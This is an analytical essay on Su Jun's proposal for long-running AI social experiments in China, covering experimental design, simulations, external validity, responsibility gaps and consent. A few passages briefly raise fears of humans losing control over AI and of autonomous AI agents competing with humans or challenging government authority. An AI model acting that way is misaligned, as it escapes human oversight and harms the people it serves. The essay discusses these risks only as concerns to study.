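# Su Jun's proposal for AI social experiments

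## What did Su Jun propose in 2019, and why?

Su Jun (苏竣) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019 he has argued that China should learn how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people, organisations and society by running long experiments in real settings, and base its policy on the results. He calls this research the AI social experiment (人工智能社会实验). The wider practice of using systematic research to make and revise policy is called evidence-based governance (循证治理).

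Su came to AI from science and technology policy. Tsinghua University's staff profile *Su Jun* (2020) lists a doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University. A second Tsinghua profile, *SU Jun*, lists a research stay at the Harvard Kennedy School under the policy scholar Lewis Branscomb and a textbook on science and technology policy that many universities use. He now heads Tsinghua's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance and the academic committee of the university's public policy school, according to 肖's *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理* (2026).

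A social experiment is ordinarily a study of people or organisations in real settings that compares what happens with and without some change. If a city puts an AI tutor into half of its schools, for example, researchers can compare the pupils in the two halves. Su and Huang Cui (黄萃), a professor of public administration at Zhejiang University, gave a looser definition in an article for the newspaper *Guangming Daily* on 26 December 2019, which appears in full in 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地（北京）'s *智慧教育资讯* (2022), a newsletter from Beijing Normal University. They define a social experiment as a study of people and organisations in real situations where a social process, a political process or a technical change has produced something close to the conditions of an ideal experiment. Under this definition, researchers need not make the change themselves, and no one has to assign the technology at random.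 Tong Lili (童莉莉), who writes on education in the same newsletter, acknowledges that scholars have not agreed on a definition. The definition matters because calling a study an "experiment" can make people trust it more than its design justifies.

Su calls the form of society that follows the industrial one the "intelligent society" (智能社会). In *智能社会研究* ("Research on the intelligent society"), a later book, Su's team defines it as a stage in which intelligent technologies are widely used and human and machine intelligence develop together. The team distinguishes it from a digital society, which turns things into data, and a networked society, which connects them, because in an intelligent society machines also analyse and decide.

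### The appeal and the article

The proposal began in the spring of 2019, when Su and nine other scholars called on the country to carry out AI social experiments and explore a Chinese path for governing the intelligent society. Su and Huang later said the group behind the idea drew on computer science, sociology, psychology and medicine.

Chinese officials and commentators were already worried about AI's social effects when Su made his appeal. The State Council, China's cabinet, had warned in its AI plan of July 2017 that the technology could disrupt employment, law, ethics and privacy. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, lectured members of the national legislature on AI's social impact. In October 2018 Xi Jinping called for several disciplines to work together on AI's legal, ethical and social problems. A commentary on the news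 site 环球网 (2019) argued that China's internet had prospered by developing first and governing later, but that this would no longer work for AI, whose effects on privacy, ethics and jobs nobody fully understood. The demand for research therefore existed before Su spoke, and he added a method for doing it.

Officials took up the idea quickly, and by August 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology had written social experiments into its guidelines for AI pilot zones. Su and Huang, who mention this in their December article, were therefore explaining to general readers an idea that a ministry had already accepted. This may be why they spend little time on objections.

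In the book, Su's team claims that the spring appeal was the first formal proposal of the intelligent society as a concept. The phrase itself is older. A footnote in the book cites a Japanese government plan of January 2016, which used the term "super-intelligent society", and the State Council's 2017 plan, which made building an intelligent society one of its tasks. The team argues that earlier writers mostly meant the use of intelligent technology as a tool for governing. That is a fair description of the 2017 plan, which discusses applying AI to administration, courts, cities and the environment in the relevant passage. The Japanese plan is harder to reconcile with the team's claim, since Su and Huang themselves credited Japan in December 2019 with the concept of a super-intelligent "Society 5.0". Their article also describes the intelligent society in only one clause, as a society founded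 on scientific progress and industrial innovation. It is still fair to say that Su and his colleagues built a theory around the phrase over several years. The phrase has since become official vocabulary. 王 (2026) noted in *让智能社会更加可感可及* that the State Council wants China to fully enter a new stage of the intelligent society by 2035.

### The argument

Su and Huang begin with the idea that technology brings both benefits and harms, which they trace back to the scientific revolution of the sixteenth century. They write that AI could free people from dangerous and tedious work, so that even those who do not work live well. But they say AI differs from earlier machines because it can think and decide as people do, and they ask whether a machine that decides in a person's place will weigh ethics, feeling and culture as well as efficiency. Few readers would dispute that AI brings both benefits and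 harms, but the article supports its stronger claim, that AI magnifies both, with historical analogy and quotations from famous people rather than measurements. This weakness matters less than it might, because Su's complaint is that such measurements are lacking.

Su and Huang also wrote that the use of AI had only just begun, that lock-in had not yet happened, and that this was a good time to study AI's effects and correct its course. Lock-in is the point at which so much equipment, habit and money depends on a technology that it becomes too hard to change.

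Most of the proposal's urgency depends on the claim that early experiments can reveal AI's effects while there is still time to act, and this claim is the hardest part to defend. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can still change a technology while it is young but do not know what it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become difficult. Early experiments can help only with effects that show up in early, small-scale use. A tutoring program may alter a teacher's day within a term, but other effects take years or appear only once most of society is using the technology. Xue Lan (薛澜), a colleague of Su's at Tsinghua, told the newsletter Pekingnology that AI's systemic risks, meaning its impact on different parts of society, are only starting to appear because society as a whole has not yet adopted it. This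 supports Su by suggesting that there was still time in 2019, but it also means that experiments that year could not have caught effects that did not yet exist.

Su's team writes in the book that generative AI, which produces text and images, has thoroughly reshaped society. An experiment on the systems of 2019 would have revealed little about people who now ask chatbots questions. There is also some tension between wanting long experiments and wanting early answers, since a ten-year study gives full results only after ten years. Su and Huang partly address this by calling for continuous observation and repeated assessment as problems emerge, with standards changing in response. If the experiments produce regular interim results, policymakers can use them before the study ends, although these are less certain than the final results.

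Lock-in may also be less final than the argument implies. In *人工智能的决策替代与社会缓冲*, 陈 and 李 studied a power plant where AI took over some of the engineers' decisions and disturbed the existing hierarchy. People at the plant softened the technology's impact by rewriting algorithms and strategically dropping some of them. One plant proves little about a national platform with hundreds of millions of users, but people there changed a system after it was installed, which makes the deadline look less strict.

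Su and Huang also say that governing AI well requires a full and systematic understanding of the society that AI is creating. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because governments make rules before they have such an understanding, and sometimes they should. The European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019 based on principles such as respect for human autonomy and the prevention of harm, and a Chinese expert committee issued eight principles that June. Neither had to wait for an experiment. Su's point holds for questions of fact, such as whether an AI tutor widens the gap between strong and weak pupils, but whether an employer may secretly film its staff is mainly a question of rights. Xue favours a different source of knowledge. In an essay reprinted in the Beijing Normal University newsletter, he observes that firms and governments both lack full information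 about a new technology, and he recommends that they talk to each other and that rules adjust quickly. Talking is faster than running an experiment, but the firms have an interest in what the government hears.

Su and Huang argue that this understanding depends on evidence from practice, above all from social experiments. They cite the Hawthorne studies of American factory workers about a century ago as a precedent from the industrial age. The case for studying AI in real settings is strong. Xue (2026) argued in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* that AI's economic and social impact will depend on its capabilities and on the institutions and culture around it, which laboratory tests can't measure. The case for experiments in particular is weaker, because the power plant study produced its findings by closely observing one organisation in a real setting. Since AI's impact depends on institutions,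 a result from one city may not hold in another.

Su and Huang therefore conclude that China should immediately start "long-cycle, wide-field, multidisciplinary" experiments (长周期、宽领域、多学科). They want researchers to start small, so that they can identify AI's shocks without disturbing society on a large scale. This condition is humane but odd, because most of the dangers they have in mind are large.

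### The dangers

Su and Huang sort fears about AI into two groups: loss of control over the technology and disruption of the social order. For the first, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought AI might be the last great event in human history, and Elon Musk, who called it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. They also cite a scene from the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth* in which an astronaut suspects a space station's control system of defecting. For the second, they cite the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who sees the real threat in AI's effects on work and the distribution of wealth. The fear is that machines will take jobs in factories and then in services, money will collect in a few hands, and political trouble will follow. The dangers Su and Huang want to avert are mass unemployment, a widening gap in wealth, deeper digital and information divides, stagnation in spiritual and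 cultural life, and loss of control over the technology.

They give the social order more weight. They write that the harm AI does is fundamentally a blow to a humane civilisation that took centuries to build, and that the remedy is to develop the humanities and social sciences alongside engineering. Both are professors of public administration, so this conclusion favours their own field, but it could still be right. The remedy leaves the risk of losing control of AI largely unaddressed. Researchers can follow what a hiring program does to job applicants, but they cannot responsibly let a powerful system escape human control to see what happens. The article's only response to that danger is a general call for attention to ethics throughout research and development.

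Su and Huang want policy to balance "risk-oriented" institutions, which follow the market and encourage people to take chances, with "safety-oriented" institutions, which put people and society first. Repeated assessment of AI's effects would maintain this balance by improving the standards for data, algorithmic responsibility and the choice of technical paths. Su and Huang do not say how bad a finding would have to be to slow or stop a product, so the balance depends on whoever interprets the results. They are not asking for a slower pace overall, and the article ends by urging China to seize the initiative and lead the world in AI.

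By 2025 the list of problems looked different. Su and Wei (2025), in *迈向智能社会*, warned of clashing values, disorder in economic activity, extreme complexity in managing society, confusion in what people know and believe, and soaring energy use. They also called for a shift from using AI to govern society towards governing the society that AI creates. The same work is the source of five features of the intelligent society, which Su's team explains in the book:

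- Information abundance. Collecting and spreading information costs very little, so people have too much of it, and recommendation algorithms and AI errors distort what reaches them.
- Instant feedback. Quick rewards crowd out slow thought, and stable relationships give way to looser ones that promise immediate satisfaction.
- Reshaped cognition. AI-made works strain copyright, and life online produces new norms and values.
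- Dissolving organisations. Platform companies create flexible jobs, and the traditional workplace loses its role in holding society together and protecting workers.
- Turbulence at the margins. Online networks give marginal groups a power to mobilise that they never had, at the expense of established elites.

Su repeated these features in a speech on 17 October 2026, which 肖 reported, and named ten problems: information cocoons (feeds that show people only what suits them), group polarisation, manipulation of public opinion, platform power, energy use, internet addiction, confusion of knowledge, upheaval in employment, long-tail power (the combined weight of many small, scattered groups) and machine minds.

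Of the dangers named in 2019, only employment clearly reappears among the ten problems. Platform power is somewhat related to the earlier fear of concentrated wealth, but the digital divide is no longer listed, and several new problems concern what people believe and who can influence them. These changes partly reflect generative AI, which the team says has ended the human monopoly on producing knowledge. They also partly reflect a concern for political order, since the team worries that AI could acquire its own authority and challenge the existing system of government. Privacy is on neither list, although the State Council named it as a risk in 2017 and the book discusses it elsewhere. In 肖's account of the speech, Su does not tie any of the ten problems to the result of an experiment, and they read as a research agenda, much as the 2019 dangers did.

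Loss of control is not mentioned by name either. The closest term is "machine minds", which 肖 does not explain, though the book suggests a likely meaning. Su's team expects AI agents to participate in society alongside people and organisations. After training, some may gain considerable autonomy, perhaps enough to compete with humans, and society would then have to work out their standing, powers and responsibilities.

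## How is an AI social experiment meant to be designed?

In 2019 Su and Huang explained why China needed AI social experiments but said little about how to run one. Su wrote about the method in two later works. His six-page article *Evidence-Based Research on Intelligent Society Governance by Social Experiments* (2022) appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Intelligent Society*. In 2023 he and Huang published a book, *社会实验理论与方法评介* ("A review of the theory and methods of social experiments").

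Su gives social experiments three tasks in the article, and his team repeats them in its later book. The first is to find out how new technology changes organisations and people's behaviour, so that researchers can forecast where society is heading. The second is to identify AI's risks and benefits in areas such as health, privacy, the economy and social order. The third is to help governments and companies balance those risks and benefits. To track risks, Su wants researchers to combine data from physical sensors with data on social behaviour and follow the results in real time. This monitoring could show that residents of a care home walk less after a robot arrives, but not whether the robot is the reason.

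Elsewhere, Su's team traces social experiments to the pragmatism of the American philosopher John Dewey and makes a stronger claim about causes, saying that the experiments help researchers reach robust causal inferences, meaning well-supported conclusions that one thing produced another. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 definition, which accepts situations that only approximate an ideal experiment. Other Chinese scholars use different definitions. Wu Jueyu (吴珏彧) and Dai Hengchen (戴恒琛), in their textbook chapter *田野实验* ("Field experiments"), count a field experiment as a type of randomised controlled trial. Yu Xue (于雪) and Li Lun (李伦), in *人工智能社会实验的伦理关切* (2023), apply the term "AI social experiment" to introducing some AI into society and closely monitoring what happens.

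Su's team also uses "experiment" to describe a way of governing. In "experimentalist governance" (实验主义治理), people try things locally, review the results and adjust. This may be sensible when nobody can write a full plan, but people who keep adjusting a town's AI system will not necessarily learn which adjustment helped.

### What the demands add and cost

Su wants the experiments to be long, cover many fields and involve several disciplines. His team also wants researchers to look for effects on individuals, organisations and society. *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), a set of standardisation guidelines, uses a similar division into micro, meso and macro levels. Each of these demands makes a study more informative but harder to run.

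A long study can catch effects that build up slowly, such as nurses losing skills they no longer practise. But if 15% of the remaining participants dropped out each year, fewer than a fifth would be left after ten years, and they might differ from those who had gone. Developers also update their products, so a ten-year trial of an AI assistant would test many versions of it. People in the comparison group may also start using similar products, which shrinks the difference the researchers want to measure.

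Covering many fields helps researchers see whether an effect comes from AI in general or from one use of it. A Chinese session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, *Explore the road of intelligent social governance in advance* (2022), listed seven fields: education, health, elderly care, community governance, urban management, environmental governance and sport. If researchers tested one outcome at each of the three levels in every field, they would run 21 tests. Even if AI had no effect, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming their main outcome in advance. Covering more fields also leaves less money for each, and there is no obvious way to average an exam score with a measure of air pollution.

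An experiment benefits from several disciplines because engineers can record what an AI system recommended, psychologists can measure loneliness and doctors can measure health. Without the engineers' records, researchers may not be able to tell whether staff followed the system's advice. Combining the results is difficult, however. Tong's design for education experiments would treat schools as "white boxes" whose workings researchers can see, families as grey or black boxes, and society as a giant complex system. Her tools range from statistical models to models of how information spreads, and a finding from one model may have no clear meaning in another.

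Researchers need to measure effects at several levels because the results can conflict. An AI assistant might please the residents of a care home while allowing its owner to employ fewer carers, which could push down wages across the city. A survey of residents would miss most of this. Society is the hardest level to study because there is often nothing to compare it with. Tong counts China's switch to home learning in early 2020, which involved 530,000 schools and 280 million students, as a large social experiment. But the switch was nationwide, so there was no ordinary group of Chinese pupils still at school for comparison.

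### Which designs support causal claims?

A study's power to show that AI caused something depends largely on who received the AI and why.

| Design | How people or places come to have the AI | Support for a causal claim | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised field trial | Researchers draw lots | Strong | Few people drop out, and the AI does not affect the comparison group |
| Natural experiment | Events or officials decide | Strong to weak, depending on the case | Whatever decided who got the AI did not otherwise affect the outcome |
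| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | Any process | Moderate | Both groups would have followed the same trend without the AI |
| Plain monitoring | Any process | Very weak | Nothing else that matters changed |

Wang Siqi's (王思琦) *公共管理与政策研究中的实地实验* (2018) explains the advantage of random assignment, or deciding by lot who receives something. In ordinary surveys, researchers have to think of every factor that might distort a comparison and adjust for it. For example, if rich care homes buy AI and also serve better food, their residents may be happier because of the food. If a lottery decides which homes get AI, wealth no longer affects who gets it and any other differences between the groups are due to chance, so researchers don't need to measure the food or even think of it.

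The designs in the table can overlap, because "natural experiment" describes how the groups came about, while a before-and-after comparison is a way of analysing them. Chu Erming (楚尔鸣) and Tang Xiya (唐茜雅) combined the two in *智慧城市建设提升市域社会治理能力机制研究* (2022), a study of China's smart-city pilots. They compared pilot cities with others, using data on 208 cities from 2005 to 2020, and estimated that the pilots raised cities' capacity for social governance by 102% on average, as measured by an index they built themselves. An effect this large calls for some caution. The government did not choose the pilot cities at random, and if it favoured cities that were already improving quickly, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

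Tong's own example is closer to monitoring. Testers spent three months trying 100 educational apps at a primary school in Guangzhou and a middle school in Xiong'an, and scored them on 18 items covering their logic, performance and interface. The stated question was whether such apps lighten pupils' workload and make learning more efficient. However, the design had no comparison group of pupils, so it could show that an app runs well and is easy to use, but not that it reduces homework.

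### A worked example from elder care

China's central commission for cybersecurity called for an elder-care experiment in its national plan of December 2021, which the Beijing Normal University newsletter excerpts. The commission asked researchers to explore the "correlation" between the use of AI and old people's happiness. A correlation would probably be easy to find but hard to interpret, since a well-funded centre can afford both AI and extra carers.

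Here is an invented example of a better design. Forty centres with 50 residents each take part, and 20 of the centres introduce AI assistants. On a scale from 0 to 100, average satisfaction rises from 60 to 70 in the centres with AI and from 61 to 65 in the centres without it. Someone who monitored only the AI centres would credit the assistants with 10 points. Someone who compared the two groups only at the end would credit them with 5. Comparing the two changes gives a different answer:

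(70 − 60) − (65 − 61) = 10 − 4 = 6 points

This calculation removes the initial gap between the two groups and any trend they share. It is right only if satisfaction in the AI centres would also have risen by 4 points without the assistants. If their managers had hired more carers in the same year, for example, and satisfaction would have risen by 7 points anyway, the assistants would have added only 3.

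Researchers cannot tell from the scores in the example which story is true, but scores from earlier years can help. If the two groups' scores rose and fell together for five years before the assistants arrived, it is more likely that they would have kept doing so without the assistants. Once every centre has AI, researchers can no longer collect those earlier scores or find a control group, which seems to me a stronger reason for starting early than the fear of lock-in.

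There is also a problem with the sample. The study has 2,000 participants, but residents of the same centre share managers, carers and a kitchen, and one bad cook can lower 50 scores at once. Statisticians describe this with a within-centre correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between centres. Suppose it is only 0.05. The design effect, which is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of an average, is then:

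1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

Dividing 2,000 by 3.45 gives about 580, so the 2,000 residents provide only as much information as 580 independent people would. Adding residents at the same 40 centres barely helps. With 500 in each, the study would have 20,000 participants but only as much information as about 770 independent people would provide. Spreading the original 2,000 over 200 centres, with ten in each, would raise the equivalent number to about 1,380. A programme like Su's therefore needs many sites more than it needs many people. If a whole city adopts a system at once, the city is the unit to count, so a study of a handful of cities has a small sample even if millions of people live in them.

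### Simulated societies

Field trials are slow and expensive, and they are impossible for some questions, such as the effects of a hurricane, which researchers cannot assign at random. Su has also worked on computer simulation. In *人工智能伦理治理的实验方法论探究* (2024), Yu classes this as a "computational experiment" to distinguish it from social experiments in real settings. Su's team expects a simulated society to exist alongside the real one, and expects people to be able to change its rules and test interventions in it. Su co-authored *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes one attempt to build such a society.

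*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) recounts how social scientists have long built models in which many agents follow simple rules, to see whether those rules can produce complex collective behaviour. Piao and colleagues think such agents are too crude. Older models often represent an opinion as a number and a conversation as an equation, whereas people persuade each other with words. AgentSociety therefore runs its agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

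Each agent has a fairly stable profile, including its age, education and personality, and a changing status, including its emotions, finances and relationships. Theories from psychology and economics, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, shape how these states lead to behaviour. An agent that needs company might travel across the simulated city, meet a friend and spend money, and each step could change its status and its next decision. The city has urban, social and economic spaces, which respond to what the agents do.

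Piao and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 agents and five million interactions. They report an average of 500 interactions per agent per day, so five million interactions cover only about one day, much less time than the long-running studies that Su wants.

They used the simulator to study four issues: political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) and the shock of a hurricane. Researchers could survey and interview the agents and change their circumstances. The journal version, published by Piao and colleagues in July 2026, adds urban sustainability. Su's programme studies the arrival of AI products in people's lives, which none of these issues concerns.

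Piao and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing its results with real-world behaviour, outcomes and patterns. They report that the two agree, and conclude that AgentSociety captures human behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the simulator captures the mechanisms, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The language models' training text may also include accounts of the events and studies they are supposed to reproduce. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* describes a separate study to which the same doubt applies, in which Li Ning's team found that language models could reproduce the results of psychology and management experiments with high consistency. A harder test would be to publish a simulator's prediction before a field trial begins and then compare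 it with the result.

Simulation can still make field trials better. *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance* describes a large social simulator at an experimental site in Wuhan as a basis for cheap, repeatable and reversible experiments. Researchers could try twenty versions of a policy on simulated people and test the two most promising in real centres. They could also look for side effects that a survey should measure, or simulate a disaster that would be wrong to cause. They can even compare the same town with and without a change, which is impossible in reality.

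But the difference between those two runs shows only how the model behaves. Adding agents reduces the random error in the result but doesn't correct mistaken assumptions. In the elder-care example, researchers could simulate a million residents and get a very precise estimate of how much they like their AI assistants. If the language model overstates how much old people enjoy talking to a machine, that estimate will be too high, and researchers will find that out only by asking residents in real centres.

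## What can such experiments show, and what can they not?

Su and Huang expect small experiments to identify AI's challenges accurately while sparing society from harm. A small trial exposes fewer people to a bad product, but the evidence is mixed on whether it also identifies the problems accurately.

### What actual trials have found

The most rigorous trial that the Beijing Normal University newsletter describes is American. John Pane and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, tested an algebra course in 74 middle schools and 73 high schools. The course combines ordinary lessons with tutoring software. They paired similar schools and randomly assigned one school in each pair to the new course, while the other kept its old one. In the first year the course made no difference to algebra scores. In the second year the estimated gain was enough to lift an average student by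 about eight percentile points in both kinds of school, but it was statistically significant only in the high schools.

This supports Su's demand for long experiments, because a one-year trial would have suggested that the software had no effect. It also counts against starting with very small trials. If 74 middle schools were too few to confirm a gain of that size, a trial in two or three schools would probably miss it.

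An average can also hide people who lose out. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which some customer service staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba used a generative AI assistant. Service became faster and better overall, and the weakest staff gained most, but the best staff got worse.

Other Chinese researchers are running randomised trials in schools, so the method is feasible in China. A team from Peking University and Xi'an Jiaotong University has carried out the first round of a trial in rural Shaanxi to see whether AI can narrow the urban-rural education gap, according to Peking University's *Research Team of Kaixing Huang Conducts AI-Supported Rural Education RCT in Shanxi*.

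Field trials by Su's own group and by the official experimental sites are much harder to find, and few results seem to be public. *The decision-making by citizens* (2024), which Tsinghua's AI governance institute lists among its publications, is a conjoint experiment rather than a field trial. Participants chose between imaginary situations whose details the researchers varied. The 763 participants gave six responses each, or 4,578 in all. They were much less willing to contact the government if an AI would answer instead of a person, especially an AI that learns from data rather than following written rules. Young, highly educated people were the most reluctant. This is good evidence about what people say they would do, but they may act differently in a real situation, such as when the water supply fails and a chatbot is available to help.

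Tong's trial of 100 educational apps shows how loosely some researchers use the word "experiment". In her own article, she names randomisation, repetition and control over the intervention as the basis of social experiments, yet her trial had no comparison group. Her testers still learned things a school would want to know before choosing an app. Some companies protected personal information poorly, some apps crashed, and there were fewer advertising links than earlier in the year.

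Another Beijing Normal University project came closer by comparing a random sample of 1,800 lessons at 20 schools. The researchers concluded that teachers who received monitoring and support used AI tools more sensibly. But sampling lessons at random is different from choosing teachers for support at random, and the newsletter gives no figure for the difference between the groups.

The term "social experiment" is still used loosely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, describe a call for research papers with AI as the first author as a large-scale social experiment. The call attracted 724 valid entries. Agreed rules are lacking outside China too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the evaluation of advanced AI has virtually no established standards, and warns that overestimating what AI can do may lead to hasty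 deployment.

### Would the result hold elsewhere?

External validity is how far a result found in one place, group or period holds in others. China's long record of local policy trials gives reason to worry about it. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, examined 633 policy experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions since 1980. More than 80% favoured economically stronger places. Local politicians also gave the experiments extra effort and resources that the national rollouts did not get. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results.

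Wang and Yang studied policy in general, but the AI programme's entry requirements create a similar problem. Places that applied to become national experimental bases needed advanced networks, AI research institutions, leading AI companies and clear financial support. These conditions make an experiment easier to run, but they also make its site less typical.

Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 6 points in rich districts and by 1 point in poor ones. If 80% of the pupils in a trial live in rich districts, but only 30% of pupils nationally do, the averages are:

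Trial: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 points

Country: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 points

The trial's estimate would be twice the benefit that the country would get, even if the researchers compared pupils within each district correctly.

Researchers can correct for this if they include enough poor districts to measure the effect there, and a ministry could choose sites at random from a list of volunteers. A failure at a favourable site is still informative, because an AI tutor that fails in a rich district with eager officials will probably fail elsewhere too. But a favourable site can hide harms. A well-staffed hospital may catch an AI system's mistakes before they hurt anyone, so a clean record there would be little evidence that the system is safe in a village clinic with one doctor.

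### The lesson of Hawthorne

The Hawthorne experiments, which Su and Huang cite as a precedent, show the risk of reading too much into a famous experiment. From 1924 to 1932, researchers at the Hawthorne plant near Chicago changed workers' lighting, rest breaks and other conditions and recorded their output. In the popular version, output rose whatever the researchers did, even when they dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to attention. This response became known as the Hawthorne effect.

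Later analyses of the data do not support the popular version. *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Richard Franke and James Kaul, 1978) attributed most of the variation in output in one test room to managerial discipline, the Depression and time for rest. *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Stephen Jones, 1992) found little evidence of one. For *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Steven Levitt and John List (2011) recovered the lighting data, which people had assumed were lost. They did not find the famous pattern, only hints of a subtler effect. One problem was that the original researchers changed the lights on Sundays, and output tended to rise on Mondays anyway.

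The Hawthorne studies had much of what Su asks for, including a long duration, a real workplace and a great deal of data. Yet scholars repeated a false account of them for decades, because the design did not separate one cause from another and hardly anyone had checked the figures. AI social experiments could lead to similar errors unless researchers decide on their comparisons in advance and publish their data.

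Observation can still change behaviour. A reviewer in the Beijing Normal University newsletter doubts the results of a South Korean classroom experiment because a television crew followed it throughout and it had no control group. Researchers can reduce the problem by watching the comparison group just as closely and by using records that schools or hospitals already keep. A harder problem arises if a mayor who wants the local experiment to succeed sends extra nurses to the care homes that are testing AI.

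### What a small trial cannot reach

AI systems also change while researchers are studying them. Yu Jianxing (郁建兴) and Liu Yuxuan (刘宇轩), in *超越外部视角* (2026), argue that social scientists often mistake a temporary flaw in a language model for a lasting social pattern. They call such findings "algorithmic artefacts", after the false structures that chemicals can create in a cell sample. Their test is whether more computing power could remove the flaw and whether companies have a commercial reason to fix it. By this test, a finding that an AI tutor makes arithmetic mistakes will soon be out of date, while a finding that teachers stop questioning the tutor's marks might last longer.

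A ten-year trial can accommodate updates if researchers test access to whatever version is current and record when it changes. This may be more useful than testing a single version, since schools will also be using updated products. But the result will not show what any single version did, and it might not predict the effect of a very different successor.

Governments can sometimes create a comparison group for society-wide effects by introducing a change gradually. From 1949 to 1962, Sweden tried longer compulsory schooling in some areas before making it national. According to the newsletter, economists later used the records of about 19,000 pupils to estimate the effects. The reform improved cognitive and social skills, especially among children from poorer families, but had almost no effect on their long-term health.

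This approach works only if a change in one area does not affect the others, but the effects of AI will often spread. If firms in a pilot city use AI to take customers from firms in a comparison city, employment may rise in the first city and fall in the second. The researchers would count the whole gap as a benefit of AI, even though some of the jobs had only moved. A national recommendation algorithm is even harder to test this way, because people in every city see what it promotes.

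Rare harms present a different difficulty, which self-driving cars illustrate well. If cars cause deaths at a rate of r per mile, the distance they must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below r is:

−ln(0.05) ÷ r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The answer was about 275 million miles, or 440 million kilometres. Xu Lei (徐磊), who studies the ethics of technology at Nanjing Agricultural University, reports in *实验主义治理* (2026) that test vehicles in Hangzhou had covered nearly 2.5 million kilometres, less than 1% of that distance. Even if the Hangzhou vehicles had caused no deaths, that would be almost no evidence of whether they kill fewer people than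 human drivers do.

Researchers can instead count events that are more common than deaths, such as near-collisions and emergency braking, or create dangerous situations on a test track. Both methods are sensible, but they assume that a car that handles these events well will also avoid deaths. Even one case of irreversible, large-scale harm, such as a loss of control over AI, would be unacceptable.

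### Who answers for the harm?

Small trials can still hurt the people in them. Yu Ding (俞鼎) and Li Zhengfeng (李正风), in *智能社会实验* (2024), argue that AI social experiments share the "responsibility gap" that troubles AI generally, in which an AI system contributes to some harm and no person can properly answer for it. They think these gaps arise in particular settings and have to be closed there, and that closing them in experiments would help people write better rules for AI. They distinguish four kinds, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci had also set out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In a care home they might look like this:

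- Culpability gap. A resident falls because an AI assistant misjudged her condition, but nobody acted badly enough to deserve blame or punishment.
- Moral accountability gap. The carers cannot explain to her family why they followed the assistant's advice, because they do not understand it themselves.
- Public accountability gap. The officials who approved the trial cannot explain to citizens how the assistant makes its decisions.
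- Active responsibility gap. Before anything goes wrong, the developers, researchers and managers do not know what each of them should do to prevent harm, or have little reason to do it.

An experiment can widen these gaps, because it adds the researchers who put the AI into the home to the people who can blame one another. It could also narrow them, because a written trial plan can name the person who is allowed to switch the system off and the organisation that will pay for injuries, which an ordinary software purchase may not do.

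Yu and Li's remedy is "meaningful human control", which means roughly that people should understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to be fairly responsible for what it does. They want to match what they call cognitive, embodied and moral control to the different forms of responsibility. This is better than putting a human in charge in name only. A carer who has to approve 200 recommendations in a shift has formal control, but she can't check them all, and it would be unfair to blame her for a mistake she missed.

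Supervision that protects participants also affects what a trial can show. If experienced nurses check every AI recommendation during the experiment, but nobody does so after a national rollout, the experiment will have tested a safer system than the one people eventually get. Researchers should still protect participants, but then they should limit their conclusions to AI with that level of supervision, or policymakers should require the same supervision everywhere.

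### Consent and privacy

China's national expert committee on AI governance stated in its ethical norms of September 2021 that people have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service and to withdraw at any time. Xu applies similar rules to experiments, saying that participants should receive a clear explanation and agree voluntarily, give separate or written consent if the risk is high, and be free to leave at any stage without giving a reason. Xu acknowledges that experimenters often simplify the warnings and shorten the time people have to decide.

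These rules suit a trial of a medical device better than a citywide trial. A pupil can refuse to let researchers use her test scores, but she cannot easily avoid a teacher who plans every lesson with AI. Nobody can withdraw from an AI system that controls the traffic lights. Xu suggests hearings before an experiment begins, which would at least let residents object, but those who lose the argument would still have to live with a system they didn't consent to.

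Requiring real consent can also make the results harder to generalize. If only people who like technology agree to take part, the results may not hold for those who refuse. Researchers should still ask for consent, and they should report how many people refused and how they differ from those who took part.

Privacy becomes harder to protect as experiments grow longer and wider, which puts the long study Su wants in conflict with the interests of the people in it. Su's monitoring already needs sensor and behavioural data, and the national plan of December 2021 calls for a research platform that combines data on every element of the social system. Researchers can remove names, but a record of someone's age, neighbourhood and daily movements may still identify them. Researchers can also collect less data and delete it sooner, but this makes it harder to answer new questions later.

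### From experiments to trial and adjustment

In their recent book, Su's team go beyond experiments designed by researchers to experimentalist governance by people everywhere, from cities to remote villages. They argue that this is the only feasible way to meet the uncertainty ahead, because traditional bureaucracy and "command and control" policies may stop working in an intelligent society and declarations by experts have little binding force. Su and Wei had already presented the AI social experiment as the leading example of this kind of governance.

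In such experiments, villagers may notice a problem that researchers did not think to measure. But calling the experiments "the only feasible way" is too strong, because governments can also ban a practice, require safety tests before a product goes on sale, or make companies pay for the damage they cause. Local trials can improve such rules without replacing them.

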